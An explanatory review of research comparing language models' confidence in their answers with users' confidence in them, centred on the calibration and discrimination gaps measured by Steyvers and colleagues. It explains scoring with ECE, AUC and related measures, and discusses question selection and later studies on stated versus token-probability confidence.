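# The gap between a language model's confidence in its answers and its users' confidence in them

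## Model confidence, user confidence and how each is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the text answers a question, these probabilities carry some information about whether the answer is right. Users normally don't see them and have to judge from the text how far to rely on the answer. Research on the gap between the model's confidence and its users' confidence expresses both as probabilities that the answer is right, then compares each with whether it is right.

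*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a toy multiple-choice question. The right answer is A, but the model's top answer is C, with a probability of 0.46. A user reads the model's explanation for C and puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right. User confidence, which the study calls "human confidence", is a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, based on the text alone. A single question can't show whether either number is accurate. Answers given a probability of 0.46 should be wrong slightly more often than right, and even answers given 0.95 should be wrong one time in twenty. Scoring therefore requires many questions, as well as a way to obtain each number.

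### Reading the model's confidence

For multiple-choice questions the reading is fairly direct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study, print the prompt they used. It has the question, four options labelled [A] to [D], an instruction to answer with one of the letters, and then an unfinished sentence: "The answer therefore is: [". The natural next token is a letter. The researchers retrieved the log-probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens, took the values $\ell_A$ to $\ell_D$ for the four letters, turned them back into probabilities and divided each by the sum of the four:

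$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}$$

In an invented example, the raw probabilities are 0.40 for C, 0.25 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.07 for D, and the remaining 0.13 goes to tokens that are not answer letters. The four letters' probabilities add up to 0.87, so C's share is 0.40 divided by 0.87, or 0.46. The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and its share is the model confidence.

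Since the four shares sum to one, the top answer can never get less than 0.25, however weak the grounds for it. Its share also depends on the other options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities over lettered options, but that accuracy and calibration both got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. A model that splits probability sensibly among four concrete options may therefore be less able to tell whether any one of them is true than the split suggests.

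Open questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can be compared. One alternative is to multiply together the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each given the question and the tokens before it. But this product depends on the wording as well as the content. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" name the same man, and a model that splits its probability between such phrasings gives each a fairly low score, even if it gives no probability to any other person. Kadavath and colleagues cite this ambiguity to explain why a model has to be shown the answer options before its probabilities mean much.

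Steyvers and colleagues measure model confidence on open trivia questions with P(True). The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true", which they normalise over the two options, as they do with the four letters. They ran the trivia questions on gpt-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, but call it GPT-4o. Unlike the top letter's share, P(True) can fall to zero. In the study's toy trivia question it is 0.18, so the model puts most of the probability on "false" for an answer it has just produced.

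Kadavath and colleagues report that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to lie near 0.5. Adding examples mostly improved its calibration and did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. They also found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere, possibly because a model generates answers it already rates as plausible.

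Both of these readings differ from stated confidence, which the model writes out as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("I am not sure that"). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call stated confidence explicit and the token-based measures implicit. The two are easy to confuse because both can be given as a percentage. But the "80%" in a sentence is itself made of generated tokens, and nothing in the way a model works forces it to match the probability of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and they ask evaluators to always state which of the two they measure. Users have access only to stated confidence, if the answer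 contains any.

### Asking the user

In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants see a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They do not see any probability from the model. For multiple-choice questions, participants also choose an answer themselves in a second phase, with the model's answer in view. The researchers told participants not to look up answers to the trivia questions, and left out the second phase for those questions to reduce the temptation.

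The explanation comes from a separate prompt. The researchers first recorded the model's answer and its probability, then gave the model the question again, told it which answer it had given, and asked for an explanation that includes this answer. Most of the comparison uses default explanations, for which the prompt doesn't mention how sure to sound. The second prompt also leaves out the 0.46 probability, so any doubt that reaches the user has to come from what the model writes when explaining an answer already fixed.

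User confidence is also a slightly impure measure. In principle it reflects only the model's language, but people bring their own knowledge to a question about chemistry or world history. Steyvers and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, on which people without training in the subject do little better than chance. Another limitation is that their participants estimated whether the answer was right rather than how sure the model seemed. Someone could read an explanation as very confident and still distrust it. Steyvers and colleagues therefore had to infer their conclusions about perceived model confidence from judgements of accuracy.

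### Calibration

A set of confidence values is calibrated if, among the answers that get a confidence of 75%, about 75% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a set falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence. Within each bin $B_m$, take the average confidence and the share of right answers, and find the distance between them. Then average these distances, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

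$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect and lower is better.

For example, a model gives ten answers, and six are right. It assigns a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. A user who finds all ten explanations equally convincing assigns 0.8 to every answer. All ten answers then fall in one bin with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the user's ECE is 0.2.

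A second user assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Accuracy is also 0.6, so the ECE is 0, as good as the model's, even though this user has no idea which six answers are right. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such perfectly calibrated but uninformative predictions as a degenerate case.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out a related problem that arises when accuracy is high. If a model gets 95% of questions right, a user who believes every answer and always reports a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE of only 0.05. With a model that is 60% accurate, the same user has an ECE of 0.4. Credulous users will therefore look better calibrated as models improve, even if they read the answers no differently.

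ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Imagine a third user who says 0.4 where the model has 0.8, and 0.8 where the model has 0.4. With narrow bins, this user's ECE is 0.4. With one wide bin it is zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. This case is extreme, but studies do use different bins. Steyvers and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers aren't directly comparable. The problem is smaller within one study. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that ECE can underestimate the true calibration error, but say they care more about differences in ECE than about its absolute level. That is reasonable as long as the bias is about the same for the model and the users.

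### Discrimination

What the user who always says 0.6 lacks is discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUC is how often you would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. With $C_i$ for the confidence in right answer $i$ and $C_j$ for the confidence in wrong answer $j$, the formula is

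$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tie counts as half a win.

In the example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave 0.8 to four right answers and 0.4 to three wrong ones, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs. It gave 0.4 to two right answers and 0.8 to one wrong one, so the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2 pairs. The other 10 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The model's AUC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The two users who give the same number to every answer tie on all 24 pairs, so each has an AUC of 0.5.

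The name comes from a graph that plots, for each possible cut-off, the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. With a cut-off of 0.8, the model in the example has 4/6 of the right answers and 1/4 of the wrong ones; with a cut-off of 0.4, it has all of both. The area under the straight lines joining the origin and these two points is again 17/24. Psychologists use the same method to study people's confidence in their own judgements and call it type 2 ROC analysis. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains the method.

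AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that raising every value by the same amount leaves it unchanged, and therefore consider it less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for someone deciding whether to rely on a model at all, but less so for someone with ten answers and time to check three. This person needs to know which three to check, and inflated confidence does no harm if the doubtful answers still rank lowest. Inflation is also easier to correct than a missing order, since no rescaling can rank the answers of a user who gives them all 0.8. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between responses) had badly miscalibrated probabilities, but that one uniform adjustment that flattened them largely fixed this.

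The table gives the scores for the model and the three users, along with two further measures.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | AUC | Overconfidence error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 0.8 to five, 0.4 to five | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| User who always says 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| User who always says 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| User who has the model's values backwards | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

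The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it puts the four rows in a sensible order. But it can't show which of the two a user is bad at, and the remedies might well differ.

The overconfidence error deals with direction. ECE treats too much confidence and too little alike: a user who says 0.4 to all ten answers has the same ECE of 0.2 as one who says 0.8. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, wanted a measure for high-risk uses, where confident mistakes do the most damage, and counted only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy:

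$$\mathrm{OE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Bigl[\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\times\max\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The user who says 0.8 has an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the one who says 0.4 has an error of 0. Multiplying by confidence makes an overshoot at 0.9 count more than an equal one at 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues keep this factor, but some later work, such as *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), drops it, which would make the first user's error 0.2.

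### What happens to ties

The AUC formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, because it counts a pair of one right and one wrong answer only if the right answer has strictly higher confidence. Applied literally to the ten answers, it would give the model 12/24, or 0.5. It would give a user who always says 0.8 a score of 0, the same as a user who ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

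This matters because people's confidence estimates tie much more often than models' do. Token probabilities have many decimal places and rarely match, while people give round numbers such as 70% or 80% and repeat them. Each tied pair loses half a point under the printed formula, so a participant who spreads estimates evenly over five round numbers, for right and wrong answers alike, would tie on a fifth of the pairs and score 0.1 too low. Part of any difference in AUC between model and user would then come from rounding.

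The printed formula is most likely just an abbreviation. The paper says it follows the Mann–Whitney approach, a rank statistic that conventionally gives ties half credit. It also describes 0.5 as chance level, which is true for tied data only if ties get half credit. The study's data and analysis code are public, so readers can check.

### The two gaps

The calibration gap is the ECE of user confidence minus the ECE of model confidence on the same questions. The discrimination gap is the AUC of model confidence minus the AUC of user confidence. For the ten answers and the user who always says 0.8, the calibration gap is 0.2 and the discrimination gap is 5/24, or about 0.21. For the user who always says 0.6, the calibration gap is zero and the discrimination gap is still 5/24.

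Steyvers and colleagues sometimes describe the calibration gap more loosely, as the difference between the user's confidence and the model's. That difference is 0.49 in the toy question. ECE, however, measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so the calibration gap compares the user's distance from accuracy with the model's. If six of ten answers were correct, and a model gave 0.4 to all ten while a user gave 0.8, they would disagree about every answer, but the calibration gap would be zero because each is off by 0.2.

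The study also computes AUC for each participant and ECE for the whole group. Each participant judged 40 answers, which is enough for a rough AUC, and the researchers averaged these scores. Scoring each person separately keeps the AUC from being affected by some participants giving higher estimates overall than others. Forty estimates spread over several bins are too few for a stable ECE, so the researchers pooled everyone's estimates. The user ECE therefore describes the participants as a group, and any one of them may be much better or worse calibrated.

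## Direct comparison of models and users on the same questions

In the first experiment of a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, Steyvers and colleagues had 122 people judge answers from three models, then scored the people and the models on the same questions. The researchers' university announced that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). The experiment supports this clearly for multiple-choice questions but only weakly for trivia. On both kinds of question, participants were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

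### Participants and questions

The participants were native English speakers living in the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person judged 40 answers, all from the same model. GPT-3.5's answers were judged by 41 people, PaLM 2's (a Google model) by 39 and GPT-4o mini's by 42. The median age was between 32 and 36 in each group. Participants earned $8 in the multiple-choice groups and $5 in the trivia group, where the task took less time.

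To choose the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 all 14,042 test questions in MMLU and recorded each model's confidence. Then they picked 350 questions for each model, 35 from each of ten topics, such as high-school physics and high-school world history. They tried to divide the questions equally among four bands of model confidence, the lowest from 0.2 to 0.4 and the highest from 0.8 to 1.0, but there were too few questions in the lowest band. Each participant got four questions per topic, balanced across the bands.

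The trivia questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of about 650,000. GPT-4o mini answered 5,000 of them without the accompanying background text, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The prompt included ten sample questions with short answers, and the model's answers had a median length of two words. The researchers chose 336 of the 5,000 questions, spread evenly over four bands of P(True) from 0 to 1. Human markers scored all 336 answers, because a right answer can be worded differently from the reference answer. GPT-4o had also marked them, and agreed with the human markers on 97%.

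Participants read default explanations, which tended to sound confident. For example, one MMLU question was about what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. Its explanation stated the answer, described what happens in an inelastic collision and then repeated the answer, all without hedging.

All three models are old. Steyvers and colleagues accessed GPT-3.5 between August and October 2023 and PaLM 2 in January 2024, according to the earlier version of their study. They also tried two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, but found its explanations too poor to use. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the numbers below may not apply to the systems people use today.

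### The size of the gaps

The table shows the scores, with the two gaps worked out by subtraction.

| Model and questions | Model ECE | User ECE | Calibration gap | Model AUC | User AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

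On the multiple-choice questions, users' calibration error was about two and a half times the model's for GPT-3.5 and nearly twice the model's for PaLM 2. Both models were overconfident, but users were more so. Many users gave high confidence estimates for answers that were wrong about half the time.

The calibration gap for short answers is only 0.024, which means that GPT-4o mini and the participants had calibration errors of similar size, not that their confidence agreed. GPT-4o mini was underconfident. Its average P(True) was near one half, because the researchers had spread the questions evenly over P(True), yet 63% of its answers were right. A good part of the participants' error was overconfidence.

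The overconfidence errors that Steyvers and colleagues report indicate how much of the users' expected calibration error (ECE) comes from overconfidence. For short answers, the overconfidence error was 0.008 for the model and 0.084 for users. For multiple choice, the users' error was 0.220 with GPT-3.5 and 0.229 with PaLM 2. This measure weights each overshoot by confidence, which can only shrink it, so the total overshoot is at least as large as the overconfidence error. If both measures use the same bins, overconfidence therefore accounts for at least 0.220 of the users' ECE of 0.264 for GPT-3.5, and at least 0.229 of 0.291 for PaLM 2. For short answers, it accounts for at least 0.084 of 0.165, and up to 0.081 could come from users having too little confidence in correct answers.

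These limits also constrain users' average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Users' mean estimate must have been 18 to 26 percentage points above the model's accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 17 to 29 points above it for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, it could have been anywhere from almost 0 to 17 points above. Steyvers and colleagues write that users consistently overestimated accuracy for all three models, but on the trivia questions the overestimate may have been small.

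The discrimination gap doesn't shrink in this way. Users' AUCs exceeded 0.5, the level expected from guessing, by only a third to two fifths as much as the models' AUCs did. The gap is also too large to be due to chance in which questions the researchers sampled. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 from 350 questions has a standard error of about 0.026, and the smallest of the three gaps is 0.144.

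Users did no better on trivia, which is a little surprising because many people know something about sport or entertainment. Their AUC for short answers was 0.593, between the two multiple-choice scores.

### Participants' own knowledge

Steyvers and colleagues combined the multiple-choice groups from Experiment 1 with those from Experiment 2, where the researchers changed the wording of the explanations. When participants in these groups chose their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was therefore close to the model's: 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2.

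When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of the same questions, so on average they would have done better to accept its answer. If they had picked at random among the other three answers, they would have been right about 20% of the time (a third of the 61% of questions the model got wrong). Participants must therefore have had some knowledge of their own or got some from the explanations.

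Participants were also slightly better than chance at judging when to overrule the models. Across these experiments, the two models together were right about half the time. If they were right on 39% of the questions where participants overruled them, they must have been right on about 52% of the rest. This small difference fits an AUC of about 0.6.

Participants therefore could not have beaten the model just by doubting its wrong answers. They would also have needed to know a better answer, and they had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation to draw on. Steyvers and colleagues point out that online workers without special training had scored 35% on similar questions in earlier research. Doubting a wrong answer is more useful to someone who can look things up, because they then know which answer to check.

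People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. At the end of the session, participants estimated what share of similar questions they would get right on each topic. The median estimate ranged from 30% for high-school physics to 45% for high-school world history. For each topic, the researchers compared participants who estimated above 50% with those who estimated below. With GPT-3.5, the group above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 and a calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.579 and 0.292 for the group below. The Bayes factor for the difference in AUC was below 1, meaning the data fit "no difference" at least as well as a difference. The researchers found no effect with PaLM 2 either.

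This is weak evidence about real experts. The ratings were participants' guesses about themselves, made after reading 40 confident explanations, and nobody tested whether those who rated themselves above 50% knew more. A physicist might well catch a mistake in an explanation about colliding carts. But the comparison does suggest that users can't rely on feeling knowledgeable as a sign that they will notice when a model is wrong.

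### Whether the choice of questions explains the result

A serious objection to the calibration result is that the researchers' question sets were harder than the collections they came from. Models are highly confident about most of the questions in these collections, and most of those answers are right, so spreading questions evenly over model confidence left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% on all of MMLU to 55% on its 350 questions. Participants had no accuracy figure for either set.

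On average, this selection doesn't change the model's calibration curve. If the researchers draw at random from the answers with a confidence of about 0.9, the expected share of right answers is the same however many they draw. The model's ECE can still change, because each confidence band now has a different weight. Users, however, may base their estimates on a general sense of how often models are right. The selection makes that sense wrong, and users have no sign that the overall share of right answers has changed.

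The imaginary user from earlier, who says 80% for every answer, has an ECE equal to the distance between 80% and the model's accuracy. The table shows this user's ECE before and after selection, next to the ECE of the actual participants.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | ECE of a user who always says 80% | Accuracy on selected questions | ECE of the same user | ECE of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
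| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 0.05 | 63% | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 0.17 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.291 |

On trivia, question selection takes this user from nearly calibrated to badly overconfident, even though the user's estimates stay the same. Selection accounts for 0.12 of the final overconfidence of 0.17. The calibration gap on trivia was only 0.024, so it could disappear or reverse with an ordinary mix of questions. With GPT-3.5, selection adds 0.08 to this user's error, half the gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

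PaLM 2 is the test case because selecting the questions hardly changed its accuracy. It was right on 51% of all the MMLU questions and 50% of the 350, so selection adds only 0.01 to the imaginary user's ECE, while the measured gap is 0.137. PaLM 2's accuracy was lower, at 47%, on the questions as participants saw them in Experiments 1 and 2, probably because each person's 40 questions included a larger share of low-confidence ones than the set of 350 did. But even if selection lowered PaLM 2's accuracy by four points instead of one, it would explain less than a third of the gap.

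On multiple-choice questions, the participants' scores were close to those of the imaginary user who always says 80%. That user's overconfidence error would be 0.20 with GPT-3.5 and 0.24 with PaLM 2, and the participants' were 0.220 and 0.229. On trivia, the calibration errors almost match, but the imaginary user's overconfidence error would be 0.136 and the participants' was 0.084, so the participants must have had too little confidence in some right answers. No participant group gave every answer the same confidence, or its AUC would have been 0.5.

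The objection applies if the calibration gap is used to forecast how far people overestimate a model in everyday use. Everyday questions come in a different mix, so the forecast would be unreliable. But the gap is still evidence that the explanations did not convey the models' own confidence. That confidence was lower on the harder sets, so if the explanations had conveyed it, users would have lowered their estimates without being told that the questions were hard.

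Selection affects discrimination less, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But selection also changes which answers are in the set, and removing many right answers with very high confidence removes pairs that the model ranks easily. Selection lowered AUC for two of the three models. GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.85 on the 5,000 questions to 0.78 on the 336, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.78 to 0.75, while PaLM 2's rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75. Users might also have scored higher on the full collections if they can recognise very easy questions, but nobody measured that.

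### Differences in scoring and setting

The users' AUC is an average over individual participants, while the model's is calculated over its whole set of questions. This difference probably doesn't make the comparison unfair, because averaging the model's AUC over many random sets of 40 questions would give about the same result.

Pooling the participants' answers can make users look better calibrated than they were. When one participant is too confident and another too cautious at the same level of confidence, their errors partly cancel in the group's ECE. With the same bins, the group's ECE can't be larger than the average of the individual ECEs. On average, participants were therefore at least as badly calibrated as the table suggests.

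User AUC can be low even when the explanations contain useful signal, because people's estimates are noisy. Someone may read carelessly, or give 70 to one answer and 80 to another that seems equally good, and such slips push the AUC towards 0.5. Questions in the experiment got an average of four or five estimates each. Averaging each question's estimates before computing AUC would cancel some of the noise.

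The setting was also unusual in ways that probably worked against the participants. They were laypeople given exam questions, they had been asked not to look up the trivia answers, and they never learned whether an answer was right. Someone who works with a model for months discovers at least some of its mistakes, but the participants had no chance to correct their existing beliefs about language models, even with a model that was wrong about half the time.

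### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on factual questions with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), uses a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells the model in words which piece to place where. The model sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, but not the target. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the model may pick the wrong one.

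The researchers used recorded games in which GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, placed the pieces. They recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom to judge individual moves from the point of view of the person giving instructions. Forty-one of them saw only the model's original messages, not the board. They rated how likely it was that the model had picked the intended piece and, separately, how confident it sounded.

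The model picked the right piece 36% of the time, but participants put the likelihood that it was right at 77.6 out of 100 on average. They would have accepted 79.0% of the right moves and 78.3% of the wrong ones, and their AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. The messages often repeated the person's own description, so they gave participants even less to judge by than an explanation of an exam answer would.

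Participants rated both how confident the model seemed and whether its answers were right, so the study is also relevant to a doubt about the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which asked only the second question. The model's apparent confidence averaged 85.5, about eight points above the rating for correctness. People evidently discounted the model's tone, but by far too little.

Whether the model was better calibrated than its users depends on how its confidence is measured. Poelitz and colleagues looked at the token probabilities for the number of the piece the model placed. Across 554 moves, these averaged 0.97, while the model was right 53% of the time, for an ECE of 0.44. In a separate prompt, they also asked the model to write out a probability for each of the 24 pieces. These stated probabilities, which no user saw, had an ECE of 0.15 on the same moves. The two measures distinguished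 correct moves from incorrect ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.644 and 0.648.

The participants, however, judged moves from a harder part of the data, the first two puzzles in games where the person couldn't see the board. On those moves, the model's stated confidence and the users' estimates both had an AUC of 0.5. Neither separated right moves from wrong ones better than chance, so there was no discrimination gap. There was still a calibration gap between the users and the model's stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.21. The users' ECE must have been at least about 0.41, the difference between their average estimate and the model's accuracy. The users were probably no worse calibrated than the model's raw token probabilities, which already had an ECE of 0.44 on the easier full set.

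In another group, 43 participants saw the same messages along with the board. They rated right moves 26.6 points higher than wrong ones on average and would have accepted only 30.1% of the wrong moves. These participants were better judges than the model because they knew which piece they wanted and could see which one it had placed. Participants in the exam-question experiment had little knowledge to check an explanation against. The discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues found may therefore be specific to cases where the model's text is almost the only evidence a user has. Such cases are common, since people often ask models about things they don't know.

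Newer comparisons are harder to make because token probabilities are harder to get. Poelitz and colleagues could read them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 in their set-up. Repeating the original experiment with such models would require using stated confidence or comparing several sampled answers, and the measured gaps between model and user confidence would then mean something slightly different.

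Other recent work studies either models or users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUCs for how well models separate right from wrong answers to factual questions and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The models in the experiment scored 0.75 to 0.78, in the middle of this range, so they were not unusually good at this, and the model scores used to calculate the discrimination gap do not look out of date.

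*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes students who judged answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini models to problems about digital logic circuits. The students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements on seven questions that no model had solved. This suggests that people are similarly credulous with newer models, even when they are studying the subject. But the students were judging which model had produced the correct answer, which may have led them to assume that one had. And because every answer to these seven questions was wrong, the results don't show whether the students would have rated correct answers any higher.

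Other studies compare how well people and models judge their own answers. Steyvers and Peters cite work in which the two were about equally good at this when given the same task. These studies don't measure users' confidence in a model's answers, but they do show that people have some ability to estimate whether an answer is right. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, people answered questions in three formats and rated their confidence in each answer. Their average confidence was 21, 26 and 38 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. GPT-4's stated confidence in its own answers was only 5 and 11 points higher for right answers in two of the formats, and was 3 points higher for wrong answers in the third.

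## Tests of how well models' own confidence tells right answers from wrong

The calibration gap and the discrimination gap both measure users' confidence against the model's own, so their size depends on how good the model's confidence is. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, model confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such scores depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence and on whether the model reasons before answering. For some of the newest commercial models, nobody outside the company can see token probabilities.

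### What an AUC of 0.75 is worth

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* uses a simulation to show that even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones, if its confidence doesn't separate the two well. The simulated model gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. If it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it also withholds 52% of its right answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

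The published AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 are well short of 1.0, which would mean perfect separation of right answers from wrong. They come from three studies, mostly of older models. One used semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ, and found an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. The other two found at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on facts in biographies. The researchers conjecture that models may lack the information to separate truths from errors perfectly, but these studies can't show that the limit is permanent.

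### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared two kinds of confidence in the same answers. They tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning, and recorded the letter's token probability. The table shows the AUCs for four of the models.

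| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Token probabilities did better for all nine models. The stated numbers were mostly multiples of five above 80, for right and wrong answers alike.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, barely shows this difference for GPT-4o. It was 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence. But GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so its stated confidence scored no better than a constant 89% would have (0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10), even though a constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

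The difference matters to someone deciding which answers to check. With the best cut-off for GPT-4's token probabilities, 94% of the answers above it were right, and these made up 71% of all right answers. The best cut-off for stated confidence kept almost the same share of right answers, 70%, but only 84% of the answers above it were right. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same questions they scored, so both results slightly overstate how well the cut-offs would work on new questions.

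Stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong better than token probabilities do, depending on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. These probabilities had an average AUC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.70 in both cases.

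Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and asking only for a short answer was enough to put token probabilities slightly ahead. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Steyvers and colleagues read the multiple-choice probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, which is the favourable condition. A replication that read them in a different prompt could find a much smaller discrimination gap with the same model and users.

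### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered their analysis plan. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so their errors partly cancel out in that average. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in people. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the actual probability.

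For the one-year range, stated confidence averaged 34% and the actual probability was 10%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 81% and 92%. Stated confidence therefore rose much less than the actual probability did. Any confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce this pattern, so a motive such as wanting to seem competent isn't needed to explain it.

The same stated number can also mean very different things from different models. On logic questions from a law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% on average and got 42% right. The corresponding figures for o3 were 82% and 97%. (The researchers kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of 230 logic questions.)

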